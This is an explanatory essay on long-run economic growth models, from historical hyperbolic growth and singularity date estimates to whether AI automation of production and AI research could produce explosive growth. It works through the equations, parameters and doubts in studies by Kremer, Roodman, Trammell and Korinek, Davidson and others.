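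In 1500, soon after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas, five regions that had long been isolated from each other ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World, the largest, was the most advanced. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs, bone needles and the ability to make fire. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the two rankings matching would be 1 in 120.

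Five regions are a small sample, and a large region has other advantages, such as more plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also predicts how the regions rank better than it predicts their populations. It matches the Old World's population in 1500 only if the effect of population on growth is about six times as strong as in Kremer's worldwide estimate. Even then, it gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated population density. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to poor estimates of ancient populations.

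### When output would become infinite

The same kind of growth can be written in terms of output:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. A 1 percent rise in output therefore raises the growth rate by b percent. Since output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate b × g, so dg/dt = bg². This means that 1/g falls by b every year:

1/g = 1/g₀ − bt

Here g₀ is today's growth rate. Growth becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens after:

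t = 1 / (b g₀)

If growth is 2 percent today, 1/g₀ is 50. With b at 0.5, 1/g falls by 0.5 a year and reaches zero, the singularity, in 100 years.

| Years from now | Growth rate (%) | Output (today = 1) | Output at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 75 | 8 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 90 | 20 | 100 | 5.9 |
| 95 | 40 | 400 | 6.6 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.2 |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end, and growth doesn't reach 30 percent until year 93. But the early part of the curve is easy to test against a century of data. If American output per person had followed it since 1870, growth would have reached 4 percent by 1920 and the singularity would have come in 1970.

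Real economies also take time to put ideas to use. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation to software that improves itself. They prove that any fixed delay before an improvement takes effect prevents a singularity, although progress keeps accelerating.

### Dates from the historical record

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve implied an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer assumes that they were joking about the date. That date has now passed, and the world's population is about 8 billion.

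Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar equation to world output, which grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues or lucky inventions, which affect later growth as well as current output. The best estimate of b was 0.55 (standard error 0.05). Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that started in 10,000 BC.

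In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output reached infinity by 2047. In a less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman gives a range of 16 years on either side of that date. This range covers uncertainty about the estimates but not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

The date is so early because the model infers the growth rate from the level of output. According to the formula, a singularity 28 years away with b at 0.55 requires current growth of about 6.5 percent. World growth between 2000 and 2019 averaged about 3.7 percent. Using that figure instead puts the singularity around 2069.

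Roodman found the same problem when he fitted the model only to data before each date and then forecast output for that date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts. Growth has fallen short of the forecasts since 1960, and output has been near the bottom of the forecast range since 1990. Random errors would mix high and low values, so these long runs of errors in one direction indicate that the equation leaves out something important about both the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth that followed.

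The equation also fits total output much better than income per person. When Roodman fitted it to income per person, income reached infinity by 6600 BC in the typical simulated history. For most of history, output grew with population while income per person barely changed. The long acceleration in output is therefore only indirect evidence about how living standards grow.

### Guesswork and jumps

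Much of the early data is guesswork. Roodman uses error ranges of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC. Income in 10,000 BC is assumed to be at a subsistence level of $400 a year. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the population figures, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

Raising or lowering all the early output figures together keeps Roodman's date between 2043 and 2050. But estimates also differ on when growth happened. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones put the population at 7 million, while the ecologist Edward Deevey put it at 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, population grew more than six times as fast in the four millennia before 4000 BC as in the four after.

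McEvedy and Jones's own figures don't show a smooth acceleration either. Population grew about 0.12 percent a year from 1000 BC to AD 1, 0.04 percent over the next thousand years, and 0.09 percent from 1000 to 1500, so the growth rate showed no lasting rise over those 2,500 years even though the population grew.

Economic growth might have accelerated in a few jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides economic history into three periods of roughly exponential growth. World output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years in the farming period. In Hanson's preferred model, it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial period, but the transition from farming is slow and the world economy has not yet reached that speed. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve. Some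 of this improvement was guaranteed because the model has eight adjustable parameters, many more than the hyperbola.

Growth that rises in jumps could still lead to a singularity. Hanson reasoned that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, world output would double about every two weeks. His estimate rests on very few cases, and the timing implied by the earlier jumps has already proved wrong. If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the two periods before it, the next period would have begun in 1976 or 1996, depending on which is used.

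Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the evidence does not support smooth hyperbolic growth before the twentieth century. Garfinkel calls Hanson's model of three successive exponential growth phases the neatest alternative but thinks the history was probably messier, with growth in each era following no simple curve and staying below some rough maximum. Radiocarbon evidence Garfinkel collected suggests that farming accelerated growth separately in different regions.

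In a comment on the post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model. A singularity requires only that b be above zero. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but said that nobody had found a simple equation that produces them. The Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The data establish that growth is far faster today than in ancient times, but they are too poor to show whether it rose smoothly, so they give little support to any particular date.

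### How the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model predicts that population growth will stop accelerating. Technology improves faster as population grows, but population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces population and incomes rise. Richer families at first have more surviving children, but beyond some level of income they have fewer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and education raises earnings more.

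Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–2020. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Extra output now mostly raises incomes instead of population, so it no longer adds researchers automatically. Growth is then semi-endogenous, with a long-run rate of n/β. The same idea production function can therefore explain both the ancient acceleration and its end.

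American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Semi-endogenous models can explain this through rising education and a larger share of workers in research, but it is then partly a coincidence that these changes offset slower population growth so well. Roodman argues that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain, since Solow's model assumes it. If an economy uses its output to expand technology and the workforce as well as capital, it tends to explode or decay.

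### Whether AI workers would restore it

Tom Davidson argued in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restart the loop, and Erdil and Besiroglu develop the argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Rich societies do not turn extra output into extra people, but they could use it to buy computers and run AI systems that do the work those people would have done. In the Hear This Idea interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu describes a new loop in which more output leads to more digital workers, who produce more ideas, which raise output again.

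The argument combines claims about the past with claims about technology.

| Premise | Kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| More people produced more ideas, which supported more people | Historical | Early data are poor, and growth may have jumped |
| The acceleration ended because richer families had fewer children | Historical | Institutions or scarcer ideas may have mattered more |
| Doubling workers and machines, and using the ideas they produce, more than doubles output | Historical, estimated from modern data | Land, energy or other fixed inputs may hold output back |
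| AI can do nearly all the work that people do, including research | Technological | Some essential tasks may resist automation |
| Firms can build AI workers cheaply and quickly | Technological | Chips, power stations and robots take time and money |

Erdil and Besiroglu combine Romer's increasing returns with ideas that get harder to find, and show that growth is hyperbolic if:

returns to workers and machines + 1/β > 1

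Returns of 1 mean that doubling workers and machines doubles output. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1, so 1/β is 0.32 and returns could be as low as 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs could therefore account for almost a third of output without stopping the acceleration. This is the same as Kremer's requirement that sβ be below 1, with AI workers in place of a growing population.

The historical premises matter less than they seem to. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even if growth came in jumps, the equation could still hold for an economy that can manufacture its workers. But if good institutions caused the earlier accelerations, adding workers might not be enough. Kremer's loop may also fit the past well, but that is no evidence of whether AI can replace human labour.

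The conclusion depends more on the technological premises. If people remain essential for even a few tasks, those tasks can limit total output. The speed of the loop also depends on how fast firms can build computers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that, if each AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, all the world's computers could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce. They expected hardware to become much cheaper, and their estimate of the brain's computing needs could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

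They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. By their account, Davidson's estimate was 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. These are judgments, since there are no data on an economy with abundant AI workers.

AI workers would also differ from the people in Kremer's loop because they do not eat, rent homes or buy clothes. In the past, a larger workforce also wanted more of the same goods. With AI, the additional output would have to go to a human population that is hardly growing, so a tenfold rise in output would mean ten times as much per person. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could be harder than supplying ten times as many people, but they argue that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of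 magnitude without any new technology, if there were enough resources.

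## What happens when machines replace labour in production

AI workers could speed up growth even if they produced no new ideas. In Solow's model, accumulating capital cannot sustain growth because labour does not grow with output. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel treat the steady growth of the past as evidence that labour limited growth. If machines had already been good substitutes for workers, each improvement in technology would have let machines multiply faster, and growth would have accelerated.

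### Machines that build machines

Now suppose that machines can do everything people do. Trammell and Korinek write output in this case as:

Y = AK + BL

In this equation, K is capital, L is the number of workers, and B is what one worker produces in a year. A is what one unit of capital produces in a year, not TFP. If we measure output in machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. An extra machine adds A to output however many there already are, so capital no longer has the diminishing returns it has in Solow's model.

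If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction w of the capital stock wears out each year, then:

yearly change in K = s × (AK + BL) − w × K

The workers' contribution, s × BL, stays the same size while the other terms grow with K. It soon hardly matters, and growth tends to:

growth rate = sA − w

Suppose people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, as in the earlier Solow example. If A is 0.4, a $100,000 machine produces $40,000 of output a year, and growth tends to 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. If A is 2, the same machine produces $200,000 a year, and growth tends to 35 percent, which is explosive growth. If A is only 0.2, the savings from a machine's output don't cover its wear, and growth stops once output is five times what the workers produce alone. Full automation therefore leads to rapid growth only if machines are cheap relative to what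 they produce.

The table follows the first two cases from a starting point where labour earns 60 percent of income.

| Years | Output, A = 0.4 | Labour share (%) | Output, A = 2 | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| 5 | 132 | 46 | 478 | 13 |
| 10 | 169 | 36 | 2,174 | 3 |
| 20 | 261 | 23 | 43,883 | 0.1 |

Workers' total income is the same in every row, because each worker still produces B. Their share shrinks only because the machines' output grows.

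Improving technology would make growth accelerate. If the level of technology, A, started at 2 and rose 2 percent a year, it would double in 35 years, and growth would rise from 35 to 75 percent. This is faster than exponential growth but not hyperbolic, since output never becomes infinite at a finite date. Firms would also have more reason to improve machines than they do now. Trammell and Patel point out that in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that each produce as much as a worker, making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient.

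The saving rate might change too, because investment would earn much higher returns. Some people save more when returns rise, and others save less because they expect to be rich anyway. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about savers, saving would not fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

### How cheap the machines would be

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a LessWrong post, estimates how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself with today's production methods. It uses official data on what 398 American industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000. A robot working almost around the clock at $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in about six weeks.

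The whole economy would grow much more slowly than that suggests, because robots also need factories, steel and electricity. It could double in about a year if owners reinvested everything, or in about two years with moderate saving. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with full reinvestment.

These figures depend on machines that nobody can buy yet. Humanoid robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and may lack the necessary dexterity. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. The figures also assume an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* notes that the United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to switch at once. The transition would take several years.

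There is also little sign that machines have started to reproduce themselves. If machines made electronics with no human labour anywhere in the supply chain, all spending on electronics would ultimately go to owners of capital. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, capital's share of that spending was flat or slightly falling in July 2026.

### When rising wages make automation pay

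Full automation could arrive even if robots never became cheaper. Suppose a robot can do any job but costs so much that firms prefer to hire people and spend their money on ordinary equipment. Building the robot pays once a worker's wage exceeds what the same money would earn as equipment. If output follows the Cobb-Douglas form and capital earns a share α of income, this happens when:

capital per worker > cost of a robot × α / (1 − α)

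With α at one third, a robot that does one person's work and costs $1 million becomes worth building when capital per worker reaches $500,000. If capital per worker is $200,000 today and grows 2 percent a year, it will reach that level in 46 years. A robot that costs $300,000 is already worth building. Once firms start building robots, they no longer run short of labour as capital grows, and the economy behaves as in the previous equations.

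Trammell and Korinek call this endogenous automation and conclude that machines will probably replace labour eventually, if it is possible to build machines that do all work at some cost. They also doubt that governments could permanently steer technology towards helping workers, because the cost of forgoing automation would keep rising with wages.

This argument requires wages to keep rising until they reach the threshold. If growth depends on a rising number of researchers and the population shrinks, output per person levels off, and wages might never reach the threshold. Robots must also be able to do every essential task, or labour will still limit output.

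### The labour share and wages

A worker's wage equals labour's share of income times output per worker, so the wage can rise even as labour's share falls if output per worker grows enough. The earlier example illustrates when this happens, with machines as the input that grows from 1 unit to 100 and labour as the equally important input that stays at 1. Labour's share starts at 50 percent and the wage at 0.5.

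| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output | Wage | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

With σ at 2, labour's share falls to 9 percent, but wages rise more than fivefold because abundant machines still make workers somewhat more productive. When machines are perfect substitutes for labour, output is highest but wages do not rise. Wages are highest in the middle of the table, where machines add a lot to output without making workers redundant. This is consistent with *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which proves for a broad class of economies that the labour share at which wages are highest lies strictly between 0 and 1 and depends only on capital per worker.

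When capital and labour are the only inputs and doubling both doubles output, adding machines never lowers the average wage. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once firms have invested enough to equip everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those who compete most directly with immigrants may lose.

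Better machines, unlike more machines, can lower wages. Suppose some firms use only robots, while others employ people with tools. If robots become twice as productive, investors move capital out of tools until the remaining tools earn as high a return as robots. With α at one third, each worker ends up with 65 percent fewer tools, and wages fall 29 percent. To keep wages from falling, technology that makes workers more productive would have to improve at least half as fast as robots do.

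Labour's share need not fall to zero. In one case, machines can build more machines unaided, but consumer goods still require people, with σ at exactly 1. If capital then grows 35 percent a year and α is one third, consumption grows about 10.5 percent a year, and workers receive two thirds of consumer spending. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends heavily on the exact value of σ. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also find that even if every task is eventually automated, all income goes to owners of capital only under a certain condition.

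People might also keep paying for human work that machines could do. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as examples. Motor vehicles replaced horses for most uses, yet spending on horses has not approached zero. But even if spending on a service does not fall, it can become a tiny share of a fast-growing economy.

If labour's share approached zero, incomes would depend almost entirely on what people own. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Without redistribution or rising wages, these people would gain little from rapid growth.

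### Land, energy and materials

More machines need more land, energy and metal, and nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek therefore add an input in fixed supply to the model. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, and their share is not rising appreciably. Suppose they earn exactly 5 percent, machines earn the other 95 percent after replacing labour, and σ between machines and resources is 1. In the long run, capital grows at the same rate as output, g, so:

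g = TFP growth + 0.95 × g = TFP growth / 0.05

Growth is therefore 20 times TFP growth. In the ordinary Solow case, where labour is the fixed input and capital earns one third of income, the multiple is only 1.5. If TFP grows 1 percent a year and population is constant, automation raises long-run growth from 1.5 percent to 20 percent. If TFP stops growing, output eventually stops growing too.

That long run could be far away. Suppose 20 percent of output is saved, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and TFP grows by 1 percent a year. If each unit of capital initially produces 0.4 a year, output growth starts near 4 percent and takes more than 80 years to reach 10 percent. If each unit initially produces 2, growth starts at 34 percent and slowly falls towards 20 percent. The price of machines determines how fast output grows in the first few decades, and the resource share matters more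 later.

Fixed resources make the outlook for wages worse. If robots are perfect substitutes for people and only robots improve, wages fall towards zero as more robots compete with people for the same land. If technology instead improves both equally, wages stagnate. If robots are imperfect substitutes and only robots improve, wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between robots and people (σ) is below 20, given a resource share of 5 percent.

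A stricter limit applies if machines cannot easily replace resources. Suppose σ between resources and everything else is 0.5, and the economy never uses resources more efficiently. The resource share of income then doubles each time output doubles, from 5 percent to 10 to 20, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. Growth beyond that requires technology that gets more out of the same resources.

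Estimates of σ for energy are often well below 1 over short periods but much higher over long ones. The small share of income that goes to resources is weak evidence that they will stay plentiful, because it may result from steady progress in using them more efficiently. A rising share would be a warning that the limit was getting closer, but growth could still accelerate for a substantial period before the share rose enough to slow it.

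Trammell and Korinek do not expect growth to reach a hard limit in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use rose in step with output, growth of 35 percent a year would close that gap in about 28 years, compared with almost three centuries at 3 percent.

Some limits would apply sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching to electricity from solar or nuclear power would slow growth significantly, but poorer metal ores would lower the maximum growth rate of 79% by only about 2 percentage points. Construction time is also a limit. At the maximum rate, output would more than double in the two years it took to build a factory, so rapid growth requires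 building factories in months, as Tesla did in Shanghai in 168 days.

### Data and capital together

In the models so far, A has either stayed constant or risen for reasons outside the model. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that A rises with experience. The economy produces output by performing many tasks, and each task generates data that firms use to train machines to do it better. The output of a unit of capital in a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data for the task and η is between 0 and 1, so doubling the data less than doubles what a machine can produce. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people.

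If the capital stock is fixed, automation eventually slows down. As long as σ between tasks is no higher than 1/η, machines eventually take over every task, but the share left to people shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, as in the researchers' simulations, halving that share takes 16 times as long. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after ten years, they would do 5 percent after 160 years. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, because people's work produces the data that trains their replacements.

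If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well machines learn them, capital concentrates in the tasks with the most data. Some tasks then remain unautomated, and wages keep growing. But if data from one task helps machines learn others, and these links connect all tasks, full automation still follows.

The result changes when capital can accumulate too. Once machines do nearly all the work, output is about D^η × K. Data grows by the amount produced, and savers turn part of the same output into new machines, so capital eventually stays at or above some fixed multiple of data, ω. Substituting ωD for K gives:

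dD/dt ≥ ω D^(1+η)

This is the hyperbolic equation that Roodman fitted to history, with η in place of b, so output reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at a finite date. If ωD^η is 0.1, so data grows at least 10 percent a year, and η is 0.2, the singularity arrives within 50 years, which is 1 / (0.2 × 0.1). In this model, data alone runs into diminishing returns, and capital alone gives at most a constant growth rate. Together they produce a singularity because more machines generate more data, which makes every machine more productive.

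Farboodi and colleagues do not need to assume that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is above 1 in the economy as a whole. Tasks can be essential to one another, because with sufficient data machines become good enough to replace people within each task. This requires that machines can learn every task.

To prove the singularity, the researchers assume that all tasks are alike, so none lags behind the rest. They assume that data from one task does not help with others, which slows automation. The proof also requires savers to keep investing at least a minimum share of output, though the researchers show that households could choose to do so. Lastly, they assume that data never loses its value and that what machines can produce grows without limit as data accumulates.

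The assumption of unlimited gains from data is the most doubtful. It rests on the finding that AI models' errors fall predictably as training data grows, and on the further assumption that productivity rises in proportion to some power of that fall. A machine that gets 99 percent of its work right instead of 98 makes half as many errors but produces only about 1 percent more usable output. If A eventually reached a ceiling, growth would tend to sA − w again. Growth could still be explosive if machines were cheap enough, but there would be no singularity.

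## What happens when AI does the research

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, machines improve as a by-product of ordinary work. AI could also improve itself deliberately, by doing AI research. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Whether this happens depends largely on how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Why self-improvement need not run away

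Let S be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling S lets the same computers do twice as much work. If a fixed number of people do the research and λ is 1, the idea production function becomes, in suitable units:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

When β is below 1, better software helps people improve software further. But the growth rate is S^(−β), so for any β above zero, percentage growth slows as S rises.

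The result changes if AI replaces the researchers. When S doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to S:

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β)

The growth rate is now S^(1−β), which rises with S if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. The table shows how many months each doubling of S takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
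|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 12 | 272 |

The singularity comes after 41 months if β is 0.5 and after 29 years if β is 0.95, so being on the explosive side of the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that anything dramatic will happen soon.

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) express the same threshold in terms of returns to research, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Returns equal 1/β, and progress accelerates if they are above 1. Davidson et al. expect returns to fall below 1 eventually, as software or chips approach physical limits, so any acceleration would be temporary.

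### Two feedback loops

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones put automation into the idea production function in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. If machines do a share f of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, research effort is:

R = M^f × L^(1−f)

M is the machines' labour and L is the number of human researchers. Output pays for the machines, which creates the loop that Besiroglu describes, from output to AI workers to ideas and back to output. If people still do all the work in production, growth from this loop is hyperbolic when:

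f / (labour share × β) > 1

With a labour share of 0.6 and Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1, the left-hand side is only 0.54 even if machines do all the research. Ideas get harder to find too quickly for this loop to produce runaway growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add research fields that improve the machines themselves. (They call growth explosive if it is faster than exponential, whether or not it reaches 30 percent a year.) The amount of AI labour depends on the quality of software, S, the quality of hardware, H, and the capital invested in computers, K:

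AI labour = S × H × K

When AI does the research, two feedback loops raise growth. In the technological loop, better software provides more AI labour, which designs better chips. Those chips run still more AI labour, which improves the software again. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computers. Automating hardware research therefore speeds up software research too, and progress anywhere in the economy helps to finance both.

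With software, hardware and everything else as the three research fields, growth is hyperbolic if:

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(labour share × β_A) + f_Y > 1

The f terms are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research (f_S), hardware research (f_H), all other research (f_A) and the production of goods and services (f_Y). Each β is how fast ideas get harder to find in the corresponding field. To see where the terms come from, suppose AI labour grows one percentage point a year faster.

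- In software research, effort grows f_S points faster. Sustained growth in research effort raises growth in ideas by 1/β as much, so software improves f_S/β_S points faster.
- Hardware improves f_H/β_H points faster for the same reason.
- Other research raises TFP growth by f_A/β_A points. Dividing by the labour share adds the capital that people accumulate as technology improves, as in Solow's model.
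- In production, AI does a share f_Y of the work, so output grows f_Y points faster once capital has adjusted, even without new ideas.

The sum is how much further growth in AI labour each unit of extra growth produces after one pass through the feedback loops. If it is below 1, each pass adds less than the last, and growth settles at a higher constant rate. If it is above 1, each pass adds more, and the growth rate keeps rising.

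### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues put β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of the economy, and the labour share at about 0.6. With these values, the four terms are f_S, 5f_H, 0.54f_A and f_Y.

| What AI automates | Sum if AI does a share f | Share needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 7.54f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% |
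| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | Not reached, even at 100% |

These thresholds are low mainly because hardware has a very low β, which means a modest amount of AI labour in chip design has a large effect in the model. If AI could not improve software or hardware, it would have to do 65 percent of all other research and production to cross the threshold.

Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. Suppose the workforce and the number of human researchers both grow 1 percent a year. Without automation, long-run output growth is about 1.5 percent a year. It is 2.3 percent if AI does 5 percent of all tasks, 5.6 percent if AI does 10 percent, and 14 percent if AI does 12 percent. An economy could therefore grow much faster than any rich country does now without heading for a singularity, though it might take decades to reach these rates.

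Davidson and colleagues also simulated a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. With the model calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, output reaches a singularity within six years. The extra 5 percent matters because software contributes exactly 1 to the sum in the condition, which is not quite enough, and the other sectors add about 0.3.

The simulation assumes this automation has already happened, so the six years exclude the time needed to develop AI that can do all software research. The result also depends on β staying constant as software and hardware improve, and on each improvement feeding into the next without a minimum delay.

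### How well the β for software is known

Economists measure returns to software research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) calculates a new estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and compares it with earlier ones. The β in the table is 1 divided by the returns.

| Data | Returns to research | Implied β | Range for β |
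|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.8 | 0.5–1.4 |
| Tadepalli's combined data | 1.07 | 0.9 | 0.4–2.2 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.9–1.9 |

Most of these ranges include 1, so the data don't show whether automated software research would accelerate by itself. If β for software were 2 in the six-year simulation, the sum would be 0.83 and there would be no singularity. AI would then have to do about 8 percent of the work in other sectors, instead of 5, to produce one.

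The 13 percent threshold barely depends on β for software, rising to only 14 percent if that β is 2, but it rises to 28 percent if β for hardware is 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give a reason to doubt the hardware figure of 0.2, which is calculated as if thinking were the only input to research. If researchers' thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research, and the rest is equipment and materials, returns fall from about 5 to 3, so β is effectively about 0.33. They expect AI models to become more capable when trained on better chips, which raises returns, but they expect returns to fall as the easy improvements run out. These adjustments bring returns to about 4. They lower the figure further, without giving a number, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They conclude only that returns are comfortably above 1, which means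 that β for hardware is well below 1.

They estimate a 50 percent chance that progress would accelerate through software alone, about 75 percent if AI also automated research on chips, and about 90 percent if robots also built the chip factories. These estimates assume that AI has already automated the relevant work, and they ignore regulation and other human obstacles. They made the estimates in a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than usual.

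### Experiments need computers too

AI systems doing research on software have to train models to find out which ideas work, and training uses the same scarce computers that the systems themselves run on. If σ between experiments and researchers were 0.5, as in the earlier example of two equally important inputs, and computing for experiments were fixed, research output could never more than double, however many researchers were added.

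Nobody knows whether σ is that low. According to Tadepalli, existing estimates range from zero, where extra researchers add nothing without extra computing, to values at which extra researchers can largely make up for scarce computing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a range of 0.5 to 2 for software returns after allowing for limited experiments, which again includes 1.

A shortage of computing for experiments is a more serious problem for a software-only loop than for the larger one. In the larger loop, better chips and higher investment would supply more computing for both experiments and AI researchers. But chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could still slow progress for much of the six years the simulation covers.

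The benchmark thresholds also assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, so plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds when tasks are harder to substitute, as long as automation spreads fast enough, so the speed of automation then matters as well as the amount.

### More researchers or better ones

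In models like these, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers without changing their ability. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this would be a "labour explosion" and that the models leave out increases in intelligence. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful than making itself cheaper.

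Tadepalli thinks that treating the quantity of researchers as a substitute for their quality can also lead to overestimates of progress. The standard equation implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of an AI model that cannot choose a promising research direction might all choose bad ones.

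Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research a given computer gets done on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. With a fixed supply of computers and human researchers, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. Improving only capability spreads the same computers over more tasks, so they do less of each. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Without it, the number of AI researchers cannot rise to offset ideas getting harder to find.

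Each requirement has its own measure of returns, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The 1 − σ is there because human-only tasks hold research back more when σ is low. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, if AI took over half of the remaining human-only tasks, the most research that people and unlimited AI could do together would rise almost sixfold, because people could concentrate on the rest.

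Tadepalli measured efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The combined rate is 0.92 a year in logarithms, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at leading AI companies, grew at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software rather than extra computing. He calculates from the distribution of task lengths in the test that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people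 could do before. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

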